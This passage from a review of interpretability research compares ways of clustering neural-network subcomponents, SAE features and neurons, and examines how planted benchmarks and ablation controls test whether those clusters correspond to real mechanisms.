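Of the inputs that require one subcomponent, c is the share that also require the other. Here k is the current number of groups, and the analyst chooses α. With 1,024 groups, α = 5 favours merging a pair when c is above 50%, while α = 45 requires c to be above 90%. The choice of α therefore largely determines the number of clusters.

### A prediction that failed

Mayner's study for the AI research company Goodfire, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested whether another similarity measure would group subcomponents better than co-activation. It used 20 published decompositions of small networks, 15 made with the 2025 method and five with the 2026 one. These networks compute x + ReLU(x) for each of about 100 inputs, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. They have half as many neurons as inputs, so the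 computation for each input is spread over many neurons, and in most of the networks over two or three layers. In a two-layer network, the decomposition finds one subcomponent per input in each layer's input matrix. The two subcomponents for the same input belong together and can be identified from the weights.

Mayner predicted in advance that a Fisher measure would match these groups better than co-activation. Co-activation treats two subcomponents as similar if they are important for the same inputs. The Fisher measure treats them as similar if they affect the output in similar ways, which makes it a downstream measure like those of Lange and colleagues. Mayner also expected the Fisher measure to do at least as well as K-FAC, a related measure that accounts for each layer's inputs. Under the plan, the prediction would be refuted if co-activation worked and matched the groups while the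 Fisher measure did not.

The table shows all ten measures, averaged over the 20 decompositions. Pair AUC is the chance that a pair from the same mechanism scores higher than a pair from different mechanisms, so 0.5 means no signal. Co-activation had to reach 0.60 to count as working. The ARI compares the clusters with the known mechanisms when the method receives the correct number of clusters.

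| Similarity measure | Pair AUC | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, continuous | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, importance above 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, importance above 0.01 | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.942 | 0.248 |
| Tangent-field (also based on gradients) | 0.870 | 0.211 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.658 | 0.096 |
| Shuffled control | 0.501 | −0.001 |
| Fisher | 0.422 | −0.012 |
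| Hellinger (also based on effects on the output) | 0.711 | −0.014 |
| Control that ignores direction | 0.449 | −0.021 |

Co-activation recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly, and the Fisher measure did no better than shuffling. The 95% interval for the difference in ARI runs from 0.985 to 1.016. That precision applies only to this kind of network, because all 20 networks perform nearly the same task.

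The 2026 method's default co-activation threshold of 0.01 gave a much lower average ARI than 0.1, although the size of the difference is very uncertain. Co-activation's advantage over Fisher also fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when Mayner averaged over a range of cluster counts, and the correct count is usually unknown for a real model.

This test favored co-activation. The 2025 paper already proposed grouping subcomponents "if they tend to co-activate together", and in these networks both subcomponents of a mechanism are needed when their input is present. If the inputs vary independently, subcomponents of different mechanisms are important together only by chance. In a language model, different mechanisms may often be needed in the same texts, so the near-perfect ARI is weak evidence that co-activation would find the mechanisms there.

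### Why good pair scores can give bad clusters

K-FAC ranks a correct pair above an incorrect one 94% of the time, but its clusters have an ARI of only 0.25. One likely reason is that incorrect pairs far outnumber correct ones.

Suppose 100 mechanisms have two subcomponents each. Every subcomponent then has one correct partner and 198 incorrect ones. With an AUC of 0.942, about 11 or 12 of the incorrect partners score higher than the correct one on average. An algorithm that merges the most similar items first will therefore often merge the wrong pair, and later merges will build on that error. With an AUC of 0.997, fewer than one incorrect partner scores higher than the correct one on average.

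K-FAC's results also differed greatly between the two kinds of decomposition. Its ARI was 0.80 on the five newer ones, and its overall average implies an ARI of only about 0.06 on the other 15. Mayner left out the newer decompositions' output matrices because they failed a quality check, so the two sets of groups are not fully comparable.

### When the ranking reversed

Mayner also ran the measures on 27 other decompositions with planted groups. This time the Fisher measure scored an ARI of 0.36, K-FAC scored 0.31, and both versions of co-activation scored 0. Co-activation's pair AUC was 0.47, so the importances contained no useful information about the groups.

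In a further set of artificial cases, Mayner varied how often two mechanisms were needed together and how similar their effects on the output were. When the effects were the same and the mechanisms were needed independently, co-activation's ARI was 0.48 higher than Fisher's. In a language model, this might correspond to one mechanism that predicts "her" after "businesswoman" and another that predicts it after "queen". Their effects are alike, so the Fisher measure would tend to merge them. But co-activation can't separate two mechanisms that are always needed together and affect different words. Over all the artificial cases, Fisher's ARI was 0.16 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.34.

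Mayner does not count the 27 cases as a win for the Fisher measure, because co-activation fell below the 0.60 threshold. That is reasonable if the question is whether Fisher improves on a working method. But Fisher's pair AUC was below 0.60 on the 20 published decompositions. Together, the two tests suggest that the better measure for a new model depends on how that model's mechanisms overlap, which an analyst doesn't know in advance.

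### A language model without an answer key

The last stage of the study used a decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which Bushnaq and colleagues had trained on ordinary text. The original plan required test texts from separate documents, but the dataset did not record which document a text came from. Mayner therefore did not answer the original question and wrote a new plan before calculating any test results.

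Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so the new plan was to measure how much the model's predictions changed when it ran with only some of its clusters. The score is the average change across runs that kept different amounts of the model, and lower is better. Mayner chose 1,024 clusters using separate validation texts, then tested on 196 texts for each of four seeds.

Co-activation clusters had the lowest score, which is the best result. Scores were higher by 0.0129 for tangent-field clusters, 0.0109 for K-FAC and 0.0113 for Fisher. These differences are large compared with the average score of 0.0080 for co-activation, tangent-field and K-FAC on the validation texts. If the test texts were similar, the co-activation score must have been close to 0.

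The comparison still somewhat favours co-activation because the test removes subcomponents, and co-activation groups them by their importances, which a learned function predicts from how safely each one can be removed. The control that ignores direction also beat all three gradient-based measures and was only 0.0070 behind co-activation. Shuffled clusters gave no valid score because they did not cover the range of model sizes used in the comparison.

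Mayner also removed the clusters selected for particular predictions. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the co-activation clusters divided the probability of "her" by about 1.5 million, while removing the tangent-field clusters divided it by about five. With only the selected clusters switched on, the co-activation clusters closed 99.9% of the gap in log-probability between the fully disabled model and the complete one, and the tangent-field clusters closed none of it. Both K-FAC and tangent-field did worse than co-activation on both measures across 60 prompts for closing brackets and similar marks and 16 for possessive pronouns.

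However, the co-activation clusters also disrupted unrelated predictions much more. We would expect this if they were larger or included subcomponents that the model needs for almost everything. Removing such a cluster would damage the prediction of "her" along with most other predictions, and keeping it would help restore them all. Comparing clusters of equal size and similar overall importance would show how much of the advantage comes from better grouping.

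### Planted failures in image data

Researchers also use planted groups to test methods that cluster inputs. A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. The aim of slice discovery is to find slices where a model makes unusually many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of slice:

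- Rare slices: a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- Correlation slices: the class the model has to predict tends to occur with something else, so the model may rely on the wrong cue.
- Noisy-label slices: up to 30% of the labels in one subclass are wrong.

A trained model qualified only if it did clearly worse on the planted slice. Such a model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those would wrongly appear to fail. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, whose errors outside the planted slice are random.

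Domino represents each image with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. It then fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the representations, the true labels and the predictions of the model being tested, so that each cluster tends to contain one kind of error. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

The main score was the share of a cluster's top ten images that belong to the slice. On photographs with simulated models, CLIP averaged 0.57. The same clustering applied to a network with random weights scored about 0.34, so a score of 0.34 is not evidence that a trained representation helps.

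With trained models, CLIP's representations outperformed the activations of the model under test by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. A cluster in CLIP's representations can show where another model fails, but it doesn't show that the other model groups the images the same way.

On correlation slices, Domino's clustering did worse than a simple baseline that sorts images by their true and predicted labels. The model's errors nearly define these slices. For example, if a model relies on the sky to recognise birds, the images of sky without a bird will be largely the same images as its false alarms.

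### From coloured shapes to photographs

The *SpotCheck* benchmark, introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), tests whether a method found most of a slice, which a score based on ten images cannot show. It uses artificial images of shapes that vary in colour, size, texture and position. A network learns to detect squares, but every training image with a particular combination of properties has the wrong label. The network therefore fails on that combination, which Plumb and colleagues call a blindspot. They checked that accuracy was about 99% outside the planted blindspots and near zero inside them.

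A cluster matches a blindspot if at least 80% of the cluster's images belong to the blindspot. A method has found a blindspot if the matching clusters together cover at least 80% of the blindspot's images. The false discovery rate is the share of clusters that match no blindspot. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, a collection of photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%. Their method, PlaneSpot, clusters a two-dimensional map of the network's activations together with the network's confidence.

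| Method | Blindspots found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods found far fewer blindspots in photographs, even with the easier thresholds. Domino and Spotlight also swapped ranks, partly because CLIP's training makes it better suited to photographs than to coloured shapes. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the rates on artificial images as estimates for realistic data.

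They were better at predicting what makes the task harder. In both kinds of image, methods generally found a smaller share of blindspots when the network had more of them, and most methods had more trouble with narrowly defined blindspots. Many failures on the artificial images came from merging several blindspots into one cluster, a problem that a benchmark with one blindspot per network would not reveal.

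Planting blindspots was less reliable in photographs. Of 90 networks trained on mislabelled photographs, only 65 learned all the intended blindspots, and narrow ones were harder to plant. The networks probably also had natural blindspots, so Plumb and colleagues could not calculate false discovery rates for photographs. The published rates for artificial images are somewhat favourable to the methods because they leave out networks for which a method found nothing, and otherwise count only the highest-ranked clusters. Every network had at least one blindspot, so the test did not measure how often a method reports one in a network that has none.

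The ranking changed again on *Domino*'s public set of 886 test cases. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that its new method usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, the winner on SpotCheck. In all three papers, the newly proposed method had the best overall result, so a ranking from a single benchmark is weak evidence about which method to use elsewhere.

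A method can also find a cluster of errors without finding a category on which the model does poorly. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the misclassified 10%, making the model's accuracy on such images appear to be zero. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study with human users, likewise found that a description can fit most images in a cluster even though the model does not do poorly on the full set of images that fit it. The description therefore needs to be tested on new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes such a check. It uses a language model and visual evidence to propose causes of failure, then tests statistically whether errors follow the proposed pattern. Its benchmark uses slices that experts defined from failures in detecting and outlining objects, so it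 is less artificial than benchmarks with planted errors.

### Curves and surfaces made of several features

The tests described so far assume that the correct answer is a set of separate groups. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, planted continuous structure instead. A manifold, in their loose sense, is a curved shape with few dimensions, such as a circle of weekdays or a line of temperatures. They describe three ways in which SAE features can represent one:

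- Capture: a small, fixed group of features is active together at every point on the shape.
- Shattering: each feature covers its own stretch, and features for different stretches are rarely active together.
- Dilution: many features overlap, with several active at each point.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features cover different parts of the shape. A clustering that groups all the features for one shape is then correct, even though the shape has no gaps. However, ordinary similarity measures may not group these features together.

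Suppose eight features tile a circle, each covering an eighth of it. The directions of neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.71, and those of features a quarter-turn apart have a cosine of 0. Clustering by direction could therefore cut the features into arbitrary arcs, as k-means does with points on a circle. Clustering by co-activation could put all eight in separate clusters, because no two are ever active together. If a single group of features captures the shape instead, its features are active together but their directions may be nearly perpendicular, so only clustering by direction would split the group.

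Bhalla and colleagues address this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature has a value s of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The h values account for how often each feature is active. J is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Louvain then clusters the features by the size of J, ignoring its sign. Features that exclude each other can therefore end up in the same cluster.

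The planted data show why this can work better than a simple correlation. Bhalla and colleagues made 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, placed them in a 128-dimensional space and added four randomly chosen shapes to make each input. Each circle therefore appears in a twelfth of the inputs, and each of its eight features in our example would be active in one input out of 96. The phi coefficient between two of these features would be only −0.01, almost the same as for unrelated features. But there would still be strong evidence that they exclude each other, because they would never be active together in a million inputs, whereas two unrelated features this common would be active together about 109 times.

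Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 features on these data and varied how many were active at a time. With suitable settings, the J values formed blocks that matched the planted shapes, and the features in each block reproduced the corresponding shape. A score for capture peaked at about four active features, but the blocks were clearest with about eight to 16. By our calculation, the higher range fits the definition of capture better, because the shapes need 2.6 directions on average, so capturing four shapes at once takes about ten or 11 active features.

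In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs mostly spread a concept's shape across many more features than the concept had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the year's last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Clustering these features could give one group for years or separate groups for digits and decades, and either could be a fair description.

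Bhalla and colleagues compared similarity measures on Llama using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising values and the probability that one feature is active given another separated the three concepts best, while the cosine between directions and the ordinary correlation failed to separate them. This was a much easier test than clustering the SAE's 32,768 features, because it used only nine, which were selected for fitting the concepts well.

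Their unsupervised search of the whole SAE found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But features can also exclude each other because they concern different topics, such as recipes and legal contracts, so a large negative J is not enough to show that two features belong to one shape. Bhalla and colleagues also check whether a group's activity has few dimensions, and they describe recovering shapes from existing SAE features as "possible but unreliable".

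### When there may be more than one right answer

A planted test usually has one correct answer, but a real network may not. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their 2026 decomposition of the language model with several seeds and measured how closely each part matched its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for single subcomponents and 0.32 for clustered components. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs clearly shared some structure but were far from identical. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions instead of a single true one.

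In that case, a low ARI against one planted partition could mean that the method failed or that it found another valid partition. A benchmark designer can distinguish these possibilities by planting a structure with several correct descriptions and listing them all. For example, a method could correctly group the features for years by digit and decade or put them all together. The designer would accept either partition but reject one that mixed year features with colour features. The benchmark should also include cases with no groups, where the correct result is to report none.

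## Removing or activating a whole cluster

To test whether a particular cluster does a job in a real network, researchers change the cluster and observe the output. Most often they ablate it, switching off all its members at once. If the output changes as predicted, the cluster is necessary for that output. Keeping the cluster and ablating what surrounds it tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also increase a cluster's activity and check whether the network produces the output that the cluster's label predicts.

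The size of the change means little by itself, because removing any 40 neurons may do some damage. Researchers therefore repeat the ablation on random groups of the same size from the same layers.

### Spectral clusters against 19 random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues ran this comparison in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using image networks much like those in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They joined neurons either by their weights, as in that study, or by the squared rank correlation of their activity. They applied spectral clustering to the whole network or to one layer at a time, which gave four clusterings per network. The whole-network clusterings had 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks. Because neurons at different depths tend to do different things, the researchers split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. For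 each piece, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They measured two properties. A group is important if test accuracy drops when all the weights into and out of its neurons become zero. It is coherent if its neurons respond to something in common, for which they had three measures:

- Class range: how much the drop in accuracy differs between the most and least affected classes.
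- Visualisation score: how strongly a single image, optimised for the purpose, can excite the whole group.
- Output entropy: how uncertain the network is about the class of that optimised image.

Each group then gets a percentile p, its position among its 19 random counterparts. A group that does more damage than all 19 has p = 0.025, and one that does less than all 19 has p = 0.975. For a network with n groups,

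Fisher statistic = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Random groups would average 0.98. Higher values mean that unusually many groups have low percentiles. The second summary, the effect measure, uses sizes instead of ranks. If removing a group lowers accuracy by x, and removing its random counterparts lowers it by μ on average,

effect measure = average of 2x/(x + μ)

This score lies between 0 and 2, and is 1 for a group that does the same damage as its average counterpart. The table shows some results for whole-network clusterings.

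| Network and data | Graph built from | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Class range: Fisher | Visualisation score: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, digits | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, digits | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activity | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
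| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |

The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly high in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. Only five combinations had an effect measure more than two standard errors above 1, and 13 had an effect measure below 1.

The Fisher statistic was significant for the visualisation score in 15 of 20 combinations, but for the class range in only two. The groups therefore tended to share some visual feature without specialising in a class. Shared features are partly expected when the graph comes from activity, because the method groups neurons that already respond to the same images. The weight-based clusterings are better evidence, and the visualisation score was significant in seven of those ten.

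Hod and colleagues also returned to the "halves" task, in which a network adds two digits that sit side by side. They visualised the first-layer clusters using the neurons' correlations with the pixels. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so less. This is direct evidence of separate processing, which the normalised cut could not provide, but it covers only the first layer and involves no ablation.

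### Why the two statistics disagree

Hod and colleagues explain that the Fisher statistic can detect a few very important groups even when the typical group is no more important than a random one. Suppose a network has ten groups. Three do three times as much damage as their average random counterpart, and more than any of their 19 random counterparts. The other seven do only a fifth as much damage as their average random counterpart and have a percentile of 0.725. The Fisher statistic is then 1.33, well above 0.98, while the effect measure is 0.68, well below 1. These values are close to those for VGG with the weight graph.

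In this example, however, the ordinary average of the clusters' damage is 1.04 times the random groups' average. The effect measure is lower because it compresses large values: a group that does three times the average damage gains 0.5, while a group that does none loses 1. Even random groups can score below 1. If half of them do no damage and the other half do twice the average, they score 0.67. An effect measure below 1 therefore does not show that the clusters are less important than random groups on average. The random groups' score on the same measure would be a fairer reference point than 1.

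The Fisher statistic has the opposite bias, since low percentiles raise it much more than high ones lower it. If half of the groups beat all their counterparts and the other half lose to all of them, it is 1.86. This could happen without any modules, because some neurons matter more than others. A clustering that separates strong neurons from weak ones will produce groups at both extremes, while random groups mix the two. Grouping a layer's neurons by the size of their weights might also pass the test. To rule this out, the random groups would have to contain neurons that are individually about as important as those in the cluster.

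Hod and colleagues present their measures as a way to screen for groups worth studying, not as proof of what any group does. A high Fisher statistic is good enough for screening.

### Neuron communities in a language model

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested individual clusters for both necessity and sufficiency. They worked with the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, which process each position in the text separately between the attention steps. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron at the last position by

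|h × ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and connected pairs that appeared together on at least five prompts and far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

They clustered this graph with Leiden at six resolutions, using the Constant Potts Model instead of modularity. They pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

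The tests used another ten million prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has halved, and 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 82%. A community explains a prompt within some set of layers if it passes three tests:

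- Necessity: removing the community's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives at least 0.7.

Without the third test, almost any community would count as sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction. A community is also sufficient only within the chosen layers, since the attention heads and all the other layers keep working.

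At a single resolution, 5,281 communities each passed the test on at least ten new prompts. Communities from all six resolutions together explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single resolution. The rest of the model's behaviour may not depend on small groups of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups. Leiden puts each neuron in only one community at each resolution, so it can separate neurons that work together if one of them also has another function.

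### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed it for the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". The part of the community they studied has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14.

The six neurons were tested on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

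Removing everything except the always-on neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. The other neurons in these layers therefore seem to push the prediction the wrong way without the six to counteract them. The 4.99 reflects both this push and the loss of the community's own contribution.

### Shuffled communities as a control

Six random neurons are a weak control because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt. In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues used a stricter one. Within each layer, they swapped neurons among the communities that had explained at least one prompt. Each shuffled community kept its size and its layers, and every neuron stayed in the same number of communities. They then ran the same tests on the shuffled communities, including the search over many communities and sets of layers for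 one that passes.

The real communities explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. How the method grouped the neurons therefore matters, but the shuffled communities still reach 29% of the real ones' coverage. A likely reason is that a prompt counts as explained if a community passes in just one layer. If one neuron accounts for most of that layer's effect, its community will pass regardless of which other neurons are in it. Some of the real communities' coverage must also come from such single neurons.

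Coverage was 8.7% when a community had to pass within a set of at least four layers, and 3.3% when the set had at least 12. A single neuron is less likely to explain these figures, but it still could, because the tests treat the layers as a set and some layers may contribute little. Applying the four-layer requirement to the shuffled communities would show how much of the 8.7% depends on the grouping.

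### Replacing one answer with another

Removing a cluster can stop a model from giving an answer without showing what the cluster represents. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a more demanding test, in which labelled groups had to make the model produce a specific new answer. Their groups contain features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and reproduces what a model's MLP neurons compute. They formed the groups by fixed rules instead of a clustering algorithm. They measured each feature's activity on a few short test prompts, assigned it a role and a name based on the words where it was most active, and grouped features with the same role and name.

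For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", this method finds groups in Gemma-2-2B labeled "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", among others. Birardi and Paulo then suppress the groups for one state and amplify those for another. If the labels are right, the model should name the other state's capital. They also try the procedure on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

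The experiment used two controls. One is a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer as those groups. The other consists of the features with the most influence on the output, added until their total influence matches that of the labelled groups. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended answer. The first column uses the best setting for each pair, and the second uses a single setting for the whole domain.

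| Domain | Labelled, best setting per pair | Labelled, one setting | Random, best setting per pair | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random figure for US states is too low, because individual random sets succeeded 4.6% of the time at the default strength and the best of three sets can't do worse than their average. But even if every success had come from a different pair, the best-of-three rate would be only about 14%, so the labelled groups still have a large advantage. The exception is paintings, where the labels add little once the setting is fixed.

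At the default setting, random sets removed the original answer 83% of the time for US states, compared with 93% for labelled groups. In the other three domains, random sets removed it more often than labelled groups did, for example 88% against 64% for books. Judged only by whether the original answer disappeared, the random sets would have counted as successes. Birardi and Paulo conclude that matching features per layer is essential, and that suppression alone can't distinguish a good label from general disruption.

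They also corrected one of their controls. In a smaller experiment, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. The labelled groups succeeded for 40 states (82%), and a set of 22 features that a person had labelled succeeded for 38. In the first version of the control, the 200 most influential features also succeeded for 82% of states. But these features had kept their labels, so the program could try seven subsets. Without the labels, it had only one set to try, and the rate fell to 2%.

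The corrected control removes two advantages, the labels and the extra attempts. Birardi and Paulo helped separate the two by shuffling the labels among the 22 hand-labelled features while keeping the seven attempts. The model never answered "Austin", so extra attempts alone were not enough, at least for that set. Giving the 200 influential features seven random subsets would show whether extra attempts are enough for the larger set.

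### Fine-tuning one community at a time

Another way to test a cluster is to train it. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped the weight matrices, which they call modules, of three models from the Llama family. They used ChatGPT to list the cognitive skills that questions from 174 datasets seemed to require, and pruned the models for each dataset to estimate which modules it relied on. Combining the two linked modules to skills. They then connected modules with similar skills, ran Louvain 100 times and grouped the modules that usually ended up together.

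If a community specialises in certain skills, training only that community on matching tasks should work better than training other modules. For comparison, a control set replaced each module in the community with a random one of the same type, one or two layers away and outside the community. The community's weights changed more during training, but the two sets did not differ significantly in accuracy. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

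This result is evidence against the practical claim that communities are good targets for fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses them for those skills. Fine-tuning tests what modules can learn, and a module that has never contributed to a skill may still be able to learn it. Neighbouring layers may also do similar work, in which case the control would be almost as specialised as the community. A more direct test of whether the model uses the communities this way would be to ablate them and the same random modules, then measure accuracy on matching and unrelated tasks.

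### Size, type and strength

Size is the easiest difference to control for. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares removing whole components of a small Gemma model with removing the same number of weights at random. Removing the matrices that compute attention keys in the first 13 layers cut the average response length from 27.4 to 2.9. Random removal left it at 27.3, so the number of missing weights does not explain the effect.

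The random group also has to contain the same type of unit as the cluster. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing hidden states selected for their role in syntax lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden states lowered it almost as much. Removing random units from the attention and MLP parts lowered accuracy by less than 1%. If those units had been the only control, the selected hidden states would have looked specialised.

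Control neurons are harder to match on activity and weight size. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), switching off 5,228 neurons selected for grammar changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons matched in number within each layer. Part of this difference could arise because the selected neurons are more active or have larger weights than average. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) controls for weight size by switching off the same number of neurons with the largest weights.

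A stronger control uses neurons that are just as important for other tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the 0.1% of neurons that contribute most to each kind of task. Removing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. Removing the neurons for other tasks lowered language accuracy by only 0.4 points. Both groups are highly influential, so general influence can't explain the difference.

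High activation alone is a poor guide to a neuron's effect on the output. When Shilov and colleagues built communities from the most active neurons, ignoring the gradient, coverage fell to 2.5–2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities.

### Redundant neurons

Redundancy can make a cluster look more or less important than it is. Suppose four neurons in a layer of 256 are copies of one another, and the network needs only one of them. A cluster of all four will be necessary, and a random group of four has only a one in 175 million chance of containing the same neurons. The cluster would beat every random group, although it is one neuron repeated. If the cluster contained only three of the copies, removing it would have no effect, and the analyst might conclude that its neurons do nothing.

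The "an" community is partly redundant in this way. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of its six neurons with every other MLP neuron in those layers switched off, except the always-on ones. Removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. The neuron in layer 14 was the strongest, since keeping it alone gave 0.68, compared with 4.56 when none were left, but the others could make up for its absence. In contrast, removing one of the seven neurons in a community that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing a whole community therefore does not establish that every member is necessary, and single-neuron tests can miss what the members do together.

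Hod and colleagues considered whether redundancy explained their results. They argue that activity-based clustering should find more copies than weight-based clustering, yet its groups were not reliably more important. They also trained VGG networks without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should contain fewer copies, and three of the four clusterings still had a Fisher statistic for importance of 1.27 or more. Their evidence on coherence is harder to use because the appendix lists identical values for these networks' visualisation scores and drops in accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

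### Activations outside the normal range

Setting a whole cluster to zero may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training, and the damage may come from this mismatch rather than the loss of the cluster's information. Sufficiency tests replace far more neurons, so they have the same problem. If the network still makes the prediction, as it did for "an", the mismatch cannot have done much harm.

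Mean ablation and counterfactual ablation are gentler than zero ablation. Mean ablation gives each neuron its average activation. Counterfactual ablation gives it the activation it would have on another suitable input, which keeps it within its normal range. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares all three methods and finds with each that ablating a task's own neurons harms performance on that task more than ablating those of other tasks. Because the methods agree, the result is unlikely to come from an unnatural state created by one of them.

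Amplification has similar problems. Birardi and Paulo used a default strength of 20, but most of the successes their search added came at strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. One swap between states worked at a strength of 5, but at 20 it made the model start its answer with a piece of computer code. Raising the strength to 50 or more on 80 near misses produced no new successes. Their suppression step is also stronger than a removal, because it adds −2 times a feature's contribution to the model's activations, which reverses the contribution instead of cancelling it. This may be one reason random sets erased the original answer so often.

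### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Double dipping can bias intervention tests too. *NEAT* (2025) scores each neuron by its effect on a concept, groups the scores with k-means, and switches off the group with the highest average. Because k-means receives only one number per neuron, the top group is the set of neurons scoring above some cut-off. Removing it should have a large effect even if the scores form a continuum. A better control would be to remove the same number of high-scoring neurons chosen without regard to the clusters, but in this case they would be almost the same neurons.

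Testing on new prompts removes the part of the effect that comes from chance. The communities of Shilov and colleagues covered 10.2% of the prompts used to build them and 10.3% of new ones, so they did not depend on chance features of the first sample. The tests on subsets of the "an" neurons are less independent, because they used 100 prompts on which the community had already passed. That selection partly explains the low divergence of 0.06 with all six neurons present, but it does not affect the median of 0.053 on the 8,000 unselected prompts.

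Settings should also be chosen and tested on separate data. For US states, Birardi and Paulo's rate of 72.8% comes from choosing the combination of groups and the strength separately for each pair, after seeing which worked. A user redirecting a new pair would not know the best setting in advance, so the 43.6% from a single setting is a better estimate of what to expect. Even that figure is slightly favourable, because they identified the best combination on the same pairs. Choosing it on half of the states and testing it on the other half would remove this bias.

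## Reading and labelling clusters, and readings that were overturned

Ablation can show that a network uses a cluster, but someone has to read the cluster's members to work out what it means. Readers can mislabel even a coherent cluster, one whose members visibly have something in common. They are good at finding similarities, and in several well-documented cases this led them to a label that failed on other data.

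### Telling a cluster from a decoy

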